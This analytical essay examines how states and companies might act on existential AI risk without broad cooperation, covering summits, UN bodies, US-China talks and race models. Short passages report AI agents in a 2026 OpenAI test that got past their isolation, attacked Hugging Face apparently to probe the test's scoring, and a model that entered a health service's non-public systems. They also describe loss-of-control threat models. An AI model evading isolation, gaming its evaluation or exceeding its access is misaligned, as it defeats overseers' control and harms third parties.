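# Acting on existential AI risk when states do not cooperate

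## The risks, the actors and what cooperation would have to do

Existential AI risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed measures against it, from shared safety tests to limits on what anyone may build, and many of these seem to need the agreement of rival states. The United States and China matter most, since their companies build almost all of the leading models. According to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), the two countries remain divided over whether AI needs global guardrails or should develop largely under market forces.

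At a meeting of the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic asked governments for safeguards, and the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, backed a single set of global standards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to "constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). A state or company that takes the risk seriously may therefore have to act before states reach any broad agreement, if they ever do.

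Most of the worry concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Catastrophic risk is a wider category than existential risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths or severe disruption of the social and political order as examples of catastrophe, and keeps "existential" for the subset of risks that threaten humanity's long-term potential. The difference matters in practice because societies can recover from a catastrophe and write better rules afterwards, as they have done after wars and industrial accidents, but they would not have that chance after an existential one.

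### Three dangers that cross borders

*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given at the same meeting, listed three global threats: catastrophic misuse, loss of control and concentration of power. Bengio told the Council that none of its members could contain the danger alone.

Catastrophic misuse means that a person, group or government deliberately uses AI to do harm on a vast scale. The usual example is a biological weapon. A group that wants to make one but lacks the skill could get guidance from a model instead of from trained specialists, and an epidemic would not stop at national borders. This knowledge is hard to remove from a model because it is also used in medicine.

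The evidence is more direct for cyberattacks. In spring 2026, preview versions of new models found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers within a few weeks of testing, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On CyberGym, which tests whether an AI can reproduce known software flaws, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. Defenders can use the same skill to repair their systems, so these results do not show that attackers will gain the advantage. But geography offers little protection, because computers around the world run the same software and an attacker in one country can use a model from a second against a hospital in a third.

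Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes several routes to it. AI systems might undermine the measures meant to control them, or people might passively hand over more and more decisions until AI systems hold much of the economic, cultural and governmental influence. Someone might also deliberately release a highly autonomous system.

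The most discussed recent case involved AI agents, programs that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation of the break-in for the independent evaluator METR, reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI found a way to exchange messages, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack seems to have been mainly a way to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked. It wound down within days, so people lost control of these agents only temporarily.

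A more capable system could do the same thing across a border. An agent that breaks into computers abroad, or copies itself onto them, is outside the jurisdiction of the government that regulates its developer, and the foreign government may not know it is there. The slower route is also international, because a country can keep people in charge of its own ministries and factories but still depend on trading partners and armies that do not.

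Extreme concentration of power means that a small group, perhaps one government or one company, gains a lasting ability to dominate everyone else through its command of AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how some experts expect this to happen. They expect AI systems to take over AI research, which speeds up progress and allows whoever is slightly ahead to extend its lead. Eventually the leader uses its advantage to build weapons that could easily disable every opponent's defences. In a milder version that needs no weapons, countries run their hospitals, banks and public services on foreign AI, and the supplier can threaten to switch it off.

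Most of the people who would lose their say in such a world live outside the country that would hold the power. Unlike loss of control, this danger rests on the assumption that whoever builds very powerful AI will manage to command it. The difference affects the choice of remedies, because putting all frontier development in a single organization might make careless racing less likely but would also create the concentration of power that people fear.

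### Who can build frontier AI

Very few organisations can build a frontier model, because it takes data, skilled engineers and above all compute. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI, and it comes mostly from specialised chips. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. The United Nations panel, a group of independent scientists, estimates that in 2025 the United States held about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13.

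The compute estimate covers only the machines that researchers know about, and it sorts them by physical location, which is not always where their owner or user is based. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", so the model count probably overstates how crowded the field is. But even large errors in these figures would leave the same two countries far ahead.

Private firms produced 91% of the notable models, so company managers make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. A treaty between governments would only work if it changed what these firms do. A handful of firms could also change a good deal by themselves.

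Several other states matter because of what they make. ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the most advanced chips, and Nvidia, in the United States, designs most of those that AI developers use. The panel reports that a single provider has 80% or more of the world market at each of these steps. South Korea is home to two of the main makers of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, and Japanese firms supply other chip-making equipment. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked the states that host AI development and those in its supply chains to agree on international red lines. He seems to have had countries like these in mind when he mentioned supply chains.

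Middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have real economic or diplomatic weight but cannot match the United States or China in AI. Most countries have less to bargain with. According to a UN count that the panel cites, 118 countries, mainly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance, even though a catastrophe would affect them too.

### What cooperation would have to do

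Geopolitical fragmentation is the division of states into rival blocs, with weaker shared institutions and fewer binding agreements. Such blocs appear to be forming in AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes two groupings that grew within weeks of each other. Pax Silica, which the US State Department coordinates, aims to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, and had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which is planned to be based in Shanghai. Neither is a military alliance, and membership of one need not rule out dealings with the other, but the United States and China are each putting their effort into a body they lead.

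Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes a range of proposals that speakers put to the Security Council in September. Together, the proposals amount to five jobs for international cooperation.

1. Share information on dangers. If engineers in one country find that a model can break into power stations, operators elsewhere need to know before someone tries it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could pass on such warnings.
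2. Set common standards. Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both want shared ways of testing what models can do and how dangerous they are. Without them, a model that passes in one country may fail in another, and neither result tells a third country much.
3. Limit dangerous development. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Bengio went much further: nobody should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm, and developers should have to convince independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as safe to deploy.
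4. Check compliance. The usual word is verification, which covers the ways in which one party can check that another is keeping an agreement. At present even a developer's own government mostly receives the test data that the company chooses to hand over, as the United Nations panel points out, and a foreign rival has far less to go on.
5. Respond to incidents. Amodei asked for a system that notifies states of AI incidents that matter for global security, and Bengio for a common definition of an incident, since governments cannot compare reports if each of them counts different things.

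Some of these jobs require rivals to give up more than others. A government that warns another about a software flaw barely slows its own AI development, though it may give up a secret its spies wanted to keep. Limiting development requires a much larger concession, and it depends on the other jobs. The parties have to measure dangerous capabilities in the same way before they can agree on a threshold, and few governments would honour a demanding limit if they could not check whether their rival did.

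If governments will not do this work together, there are three main types of alternatives. The first is parallel networks of committed actors, who do part of the work among themselves. These can be coalitions of willing states, which bind themselves without waiting for universal agreement, or companies and scientists who coordinate directly. The second is reliance on a single institution, which gives several of the jobs to one body with enough expertise, authority or compute to do them. The third is unilateral measures, in which one state or company restrains itself, slows its rivals or prepares defences without requiring others to do the same.

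### If the sceptics are right

Some researchers think that existential risk from AI is small or remote. Amadori and colleagues group many of them under the label "replacement doctrine". On this view, AI will take over much of the work people now do and may bring unemployment, concentrated wealth and a flood of deceptive media. But it will not end human civilisation or give one actor the means to defeat all others.

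Sceptics have a fair complaint about the evidence. Chin, who takes catastrophic risks seriously, concedes that writers mostly describe the threat of extinction vaguely and seldom trace the steps from today's systems to the disaster. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats as uncertain both how likely catastrophic and existential risks are and what would trigger them. Some people suspect a marketing stunt when companies warn about their own products. Bengio told the Council that he understood the distrust, but that many independent experts had confirmed the dangerous behaviour of recent agents. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was the target in July, nevertheless warned the same meeting against fear-based narratives and science-fiction imagery. Xinhua reports that he called for wider use of open-source AI to spread control more evenly.

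AI has improved quickly, which weakens one common reason for scepticism, the expectation of slow progress. According to the United Nations panel, the best score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Doubts that people will lose control of AI are harder to dismiss, because rapid progress does not by itself show that people will be unable to stop what they build. The July break-in is evidence that agents can work together to get around safeguards. It is weaker evidence that AI systems could become impossible to switch off, since these agents' runs did end.

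If the sceptics are right, the most burdensome measures lose most of their justification. Suppose a measure removes a tenth of the existential risk. It lowers a 10% risk by one percentage point but a 0.1% risk by only a hundredth of a point, and the burden is the same in both cases. A government that holds back its own industry for years, or risks a confrontation to slow a rival's, would then be accepting a large and certain burden for very little benefit. The great powers' failure to agree would also matter less, and national regulation and competition law could deal with much of what remained.

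The cheaper forms of cooperation, such as warnings, common tests and incident reports, would keep much of their value even if AI never threatens human survival, because they also help with cyberattacks, epidemics and dependence on a few suppliers. Someone who is unsure how large the existential risk is therefore has good reason to start with these, and to ask for stronger evidence before choosing measures that are costly, hard to reverse or dangerous in themselves.

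## How to judge how much cooperation exists

Anyone deciding how to act on existential AI risk needs to know how much cooperation already exists. Four questions are a better guide than a count of summits and signatures, which is misleading because governments can sign declarations that require nothing of them. The questions apply equally to a treaty, a club of states or a hotline.

1. Are the actors who could build dangerous AI inside it? Capability matters more here than the number of flags. On the United Nations panel's estimate for 2025, an arrangement without the United States could cover at most a quarter of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, even if every other country joined. One that lacked only China could cover 85%. The promise also has to reach the private firms that build most of the leading models.
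2. Can outsiders observe whether the parties keep their promises? Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety plan by the date it named. Nobody abroad can easily check a promise not to train a certain kind of model. A vague promise fails at once, because no one could say what would break it.
3. Does a breach cost anything? The cost might be a fine, the loss of a market or of access to chips, or retaliation in kind. Embarrassment counts for a little, though a government that dislikes the arrangement may gain votes at home by defying it.
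4. Would it survive a change of government? A ratified treaty, a statute or an office with its own staff and budget usually lasts longer than a statement by two leaders who get on well.

An arrangement can be useful without passing every test. A warning about a software flaw helps whoever receives it, even if nobody could have punished the sender for withholding it. But failing even one test could undo a limit on what anyone may build.

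### Four summits, 2023 to 2026

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed its declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration had broad membership but was weak by every other measure of cooperation, because it contained no specific promise that anyone could check or break.

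Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Both institutes survived a change of government and a shift in political mood, though under new names. The American one, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024 and announced new ones in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, as Tanner and colleagues report.

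Companies made the most precise promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen of them, including one Chinese firm, Zhipu AI, agreed to publish plans setting out which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Outsiders can read the plans but cannot tell whether a company would really stop, and a company that carried on would lose little except its reputation. Several governments also agreed to link their safety institutes in a network.

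At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain and the United States, the largest builder of AI, declined to sign, but for different reasons. The American delegation objected to heavy regulation in general, while the British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security.

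A year later, in New Delhi, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration, including the United States, Britain and China. The text was voluntary and dealt mostly with access to AI and its economic benefits, so governments that disagreed about the dangers could all endorse it. Neither this text nor the one in Paris would have changed what a developer does, so comparing their numbers of signatures doesn't show whether cooperation recovered.

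### The United Nations in 2026

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was the first international forum on AI to seat all 193 member states, and it drew more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues note that in those submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (the skills and infrastructure to use AI at all) first, while most other groups put safety first. A government without its own data centres may reasonably care more about getting access to AI than about restraining foreign companies.

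The United States took part at working level. Its speaker, a senior adviser from the White House science office, talked about adoption and economic growth. In its statement, the European Union asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which presented its first report at the meeting, is responsible for providing that baseline. Its co-chairs declined to recommend any policies, saying that doing so would politicise the evidence. This probably helps the panel keep the trust of rival governments, but it also means that no state has to accept or reject anything. The panel has a three-year remit, while the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. No single government can easily abolish the dialogue, but it may lapse when that mandate ends.

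*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. At the Security Council the next day, the company heads asked for safeguards and the White House science adviser rejected new global governance.

China was in a more comfortable position, because it could endorse the language of safety without burdening its own developers and press its case on chips in the same week. On 24 September President Xi Jinping said at the White House that AI should always remain under human control, almost the same words that speakers had used at the Council. That morning Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed with him. Pakistan, a founding member of the organisation that China is setting up, warned that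 safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a criticism of American limits on chip exports, which Xi wanted Washington to loosen.

The Council debate produced proposals but no obligations. Some states have since acted in smaller groups, as with the Paris Call of November 2026.

### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The United States launched Pax Silica, a supply-chain grouping, in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Ten of the 24 signatories joined at its second summit in June 2026, including Germany, the European Union and the Netherlands. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. At the June summit, 35 countries, including the United States, also signed a statement in favour of AI growth.

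Pax Silica has some funding. In July the State Department invited bids for three projects, worth between $1 million and $50 million each, to build a platform that records where chips, AI equipment and critical minerals come from and speeds them through customs. It will start as a pilot with Panama's ports and customs authorities. The platform is meant to help trade, and faster customs clearance does not make AI models safer. But anyone verifying future limits on AI would need to know where the chips are, so the platform may matter more for safety than its designers intend.

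China's World AI Cooperation Organization is for sharing AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and Chinese officials describe it as a place to deepen cooperation on innovation. Roytburg points out that its 29 founding countries include no major Western democracy, and that China offers it to developing countries as an alternative to depending on a few American companies. China's planning agency released a separate action plan on AI cooperation at a Shanghai conference in July, and that plan does list security governance among its eight areas.

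Each structure includes one of the two leading AI builders and excludes the other, so neither can be the place where both agree on a common limit, although each could still raise standards among its own members. Pax Silica also has something like a penalty, because a member that fell out with Washington might lose favourable access to the supply chain. So far, that penalty would protect supplies rather than safety. A safety agency could use either body to reach its members, but it should not conclude from their combined signatories that 53 governments are now cooperating to prevent catastrophe.

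### The American-Chinese talks

Direct talks between the American and Chinese governments do better on membership than anything except the broadest declarations. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in May, September and November, but their officials did not hold their first dialogue on AI until September. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks did not cover chip export controls.

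China's commerce ministry called the new US-China dialogue on AI the first held under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). But American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, and those talks lapsed. The new dialogue also depends on trade relations, which could sour over issues unrelated to AI, such as tariffs or soybeans.

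The two governments reached an agreement within a week of Bessent's proposal. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists it seventh. The two sides would set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next exchange in November, and open a channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The item on the memorandum does not mention AI, but the memorandum could help if one side mistook a rogue program for an attack.

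The two published versions already differed a little. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them side by side. The White House text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and gives the date of the next exchange as "by" November. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the new name.

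Larger differences appeared in November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. China's public summary did not list this topic. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and at least three descriptions of the result followed.

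- BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says that the leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition.
- The Chinese account was that the two countries should ensure AI always stays under human control, according to a headline that Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary whose title asks what the dialogue should discuss next, lists as related coverage.
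- Bessent said on American television that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He gave two versions of this, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Bessent described the understanding between Trump and Xi in two ways. The broader version is that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the narrower one is that no major military operation should start without a human being. A drone that picks its own target during a battle would break the broader rule but might well comply with the narrower one, since a person ordered the operation. Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding would go further if both governments mean what Bessent described. *Trump and Xi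 agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained by 28 November how it would work.

It is unclear whether the dialogue has met since September. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the two governments had still not announced a separate date as of 17 November. Caixin's commentary, published five days after the Shenzhen summit, still described the next session as set for November. The leaders' conversation may have served as the exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it.

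Washington and Beijing have agreed to the incident channel, but there is no public sign that it works. EconoTimes could not find out who would staff it, what incidents each side should report or what should happen after a warning. In one of the article's examples, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached any patient's records. Neither government has published anything that settles whether Washington would have had to notify Beijing if the service had been Chinese. Christopher LaRoche, whom the article quotes from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, worries that without shared criteria a technical accident could look like an attack.

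The AI channel is usually compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The 1963 hotline agreement had an annex that specified the cable route and the equipment at each end. No comparable details have been published for the AI channel. Governments can reasonably keep the content of warnings secret, but hiding whether anyone is on duty would defeat part of the channel's purpose, since allies and companies also need to know whom to tell.

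Chinese commentators see the same gaps. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites Chinese officials who say there was no time for specifics in September. It proposes that the two governments first agree on grades of risk, then on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. No American-Chinese statement on AI has so far set consequences for a breach. Gilad Abiri's Caixin piece argues that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong, so the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

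The table applies the four questions to the whole record. The entries for 2026 may change as details emerge.

| Arrangement | Main builders inside? | Can outsiders check? | Does a breach cost anything? | Would it survive a change of government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Yes, both governments | No, nothing specific to check | No | The institutes did, under new names |
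| Seoul company promises, 2024 | Leading American firms, one Chinese firm | Partly, through published plans | Reputation only | Depends more on company managers |
| Paris statement, 2025 | China, but not the US | Hardly | No | The US never joined |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Yes, both governments | Hardly | No | Too early to know |
| UN dialogue and panel, 2026 | Yes, the US at working level | No promises to check | No | Yes, but their mandates are short |
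| Pax Silica | The US only | Partly, if the customs pilot works | Possibly, on supplies | Doubtful, as it is non-binding |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China only | Unclear | Unclear | Probably, while China backs it |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Yes, both governments | No | None announced | Doubtful, since the 2024 talks lapsed |

### Four causes of deadlock

Chatham House, a research institute in London, considers cooperation on AI nearly impossible at present and expects lasting rules, if any, to come only after a crisis. It gives four causes, and events in 2026 support some better than others.

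The first is rivalry. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry by international agreement, because it can regulate at home. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its training processes or to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Each also fears that the other will reach superintelligence first and gain an advantage nobody could match.

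The claim about China describes a real obstacle, but it concerns one intrusive kind of inspection and does not rule out others. The claim about the United States seems too strong. American law does not bind a developer in Hangzhou, and Bessent himself complained in November of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Washington would gain something from limits on those models, but so far it has judged that gain to be worth less than its own freedom to build.

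Weak institutions are the second cause. UN bodies work by consensus, which pulls every text towards what the least willing member will accept. The summits showed the same pattern, as the texts that everyone signed contained the weakest commitments. Spending cuts also leave UN bodies short of technical staff. The United States has left the World Health Organization and climate agreements. The European Union hoped that other countries would copy its AI Act, but many looked to other models, and it has since postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months.

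The third is the gap between companies and regulators. Industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending, including data centres, at $527 billion for 2026, whereas the EU allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. Britain gave its safety institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than a major AI company spends in a week. These comparisons are a bit unfair, because regulators don't need budgets as large as those of the companies they oversee. They do need the power to inspect those companies, and here the evidence supports Chatham House. An American executive order of June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days with a leading model before release, but only if the developer volunteers, and it expressly rules out compulsory licences. A government that cannot require its own firms to allow inspections has little to offer a foreign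 government in return for access to that country's firms.

The last cause Chatham House gives is disagreement over facts. Trust in science and government has fallen, companies control most of the tests on their own models, and states cannot agree on what would count as evidence of a danger. Of the causes it gives, this one fits the record least well. The UN panel's 40 members come from every UN region, and they still produced a common report. At a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants thought that the major scientific reports were converging on the same set of risks. Governments seem to differ more over what to do first and who should pay than over whether the dangers exist. The important exception is that the United States and China have no common definition of a serious incident, and until they do, they can disagree about the facts when a fast answer matters most.

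### What has shrunk and what has grown

Chatham House also writes that competition between the United States and China has brought discussions on global AI governance to a standstill. That is a fair description of 2025, but not of the autumn of 2026, when the two governments held a dialogue, agreed on an incident channel and discussed AI at two summits. Roytburg observes that Washington's public posture differed from its private diplomacy, which is a good reason to give speeches at the UN less weight than what officials later do.

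Some kinds of cooperation have nevertheless shrunk. The United States takes less part in large multilateral bodies than it did in 2023. Broad declarations now focus less on catastrophic risk and more on access and growth. At their summit in June, the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, did not mention the group's reporting scheme for AI developers, which their ministers had updated weeks before. Exchange of the technology itself has also shrunk. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military understanding. He may be right, since rivals can compete over one thing and cooperate on another, but neither government has yet had to choose between competing and keeping the understanding.

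Cooperation has grown within each bloc, in shared scientific assessment, and in direct contact between the two main builders. Companies have also gained access to intergovernmental meetings. The heads of several AI firms had a working lunch with the G7 leaders in June, and two of them addressed the Security Council three months later. Whether this counts as progress depends on what the firms ask for, because they can use this access to argue for or against safeguards.

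Cooperation would have to do five jobs, and the new activity has advanced them unevenly. Governments have agreed most readily on the jobs that demand the least of them. They have made progress, at least on paper, on sharing warnings and responding to incidents, and they are discussing common standards. The only specific promises to limit dangerous development are the ones companies made in Seoul, and there is almost nothing on verification.

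Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher quoted by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might start with exchanges of technical information that give away nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could get in the way. The Cold War offers mild support for starting with small steps, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months after the hotline agreement. But they had been negotiating about tests for years, and other countries could detect many nuclear explosions from a distance, whereas a forbidden training run produces no comparable signal.

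Contact could also become a substitute for limits. Trump agreed to the incident channel in September while saying he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A government in that position can point to the channel when asked what it is doing about the risk.

Anyone planning around these talks can watch for a published definition of a reportable incident, a named office on each side, a joint exercise, or an acknowledged warning. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If the channel still has no definition of a reportable incident and no staff several months after that, it would be safer to plan as if it did not exist.

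## Why rivalry makes each side less careful

Governments have done little so far to limit dangerous AI development, and rivalry explains much of this. Rivalry can lead a developer to take risks that it would refuse if it had no rivals.

A developer that tests a model for another three months, or retrains it after finding a fault, gives a rival time to catch up or pull ahead. Most testing happens in private, so the developer can't see how careful the rival is being, and it may lose the race if it wrongly trusts the rival to be careful too. The gains from moving faster also go mostly to the winner, while everyone shares the added risk of disaster. Two developers can therefore each decide to hurry even if both would prefer a slow, careful race.

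### A simple model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this reasoning into a short mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

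A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here e stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own.

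The simplest version has n teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, which gives

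s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that number is above 1.

Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases, and rises when skill matters more than recklessness (a high μ). The table gives the chance of disaster in the model when μ = 2, a value at which the most capable team could take every precaution and still beat a weak team that took none.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
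|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race in the model is more dangerous when teams know where they stand. A team that doesn't know its position gains little from a gamble, but a leader that sees a rival close behind has a strong reason to drop its precautions. When all teams know their own and each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its capability advantage over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity. With full enmity (e = 1) and an advantage of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

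More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first against many others. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. Merging would concentrate power, a drawback missing from the model. In the model, every precaution also slows a team down, but some safety work probably pays for itself because customers want systems that follow instructions.

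### Luck, repeated tests and falling behind

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also matters. A quantity called decisiveness sets how much a small advantage in performance improves the odds of winning. The weaker state may well win when decisiveness is low, but even a tiny advantage settles the race when it is very high.

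More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety does more to improve a state's chance of winning. The role of luck also affects whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. When two states learn this, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are close and cut safety drastically. In a highly decisive race the second effect is stronger, so openness adds to the danger, as Armstrong and colleagues found. In less decisive races, openness is safer than each state knowing only its own capabilities.

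Nobody knows how decisive the AI race is. A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. The race is very decisive if AI takes over AI research and a lead of a few months becomes permanent, but much less so if followers can copy or steal the leader's work. An adviser who recommends publishing or hiding capabilities is therefore relying on a guess about how decisive the race is.

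Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American planners could not check this. They believed they were far behind and built missiles fast. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case shows how a bluff can speed up the rival it was meant to discourage, though one case can't confirm a model.

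Another version of the model drops the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser runs dangerous tests too, the total risk rises. Each state then benefits less from its own care, and the state more likely to lose tends to be less careful. This version seems to fit AI better, since a company in second place also trains and releases powerful models.

According to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is behind is dangerous when it is hostile to the leader and fairly close to catching up. It holds back from a risky technology if it is only moderately hostile or too weak to have much chance. There is some experimental support for worrying about laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a two-player race, and those who fell behind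 turned towards the unsafe option. These were volunteers playing a game, so the result may not apply to governments making national security decisions.

### One example, three different problems

A small example, with numbers invented to illustrate the pattern, shows why the same remedy doesn't suit every race. Two developers each choose to be careful or to rush. For each, winning without a catastrophe is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth 0, and losing without a catastrophe is worth v, which is low if life would be bad after the rival won. The chance of catastrophe is 5% if both are careful, 20% if one rushes and 30% if both rush. A developer that rushes alone wins 90% of the time, and the two are equally likely to win if they make the same choice.

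With v = 20, two careful developers can each expect 0.95 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 57. A developer who rushes while the other is careful can expect 0.8 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20) = 73.6. The table gives the other results. Its last row uses a higher chance of catastrophe, 40% if one developer rushes and 64% if both do.

| Situation | Both careful | Lone rusher | Careful side facing a rusher | Both rush |
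|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad (v = 20) | 57 | 73.6 | 22.4 | 42 |
| Losing is tolerable (v = 80) | 85.5 | 78.4 | 65.6 | 63 |
| Losing is bad and rushing is very dangerous (v = 20) | 57 | 55.2 | 16.8 | 21.6 |

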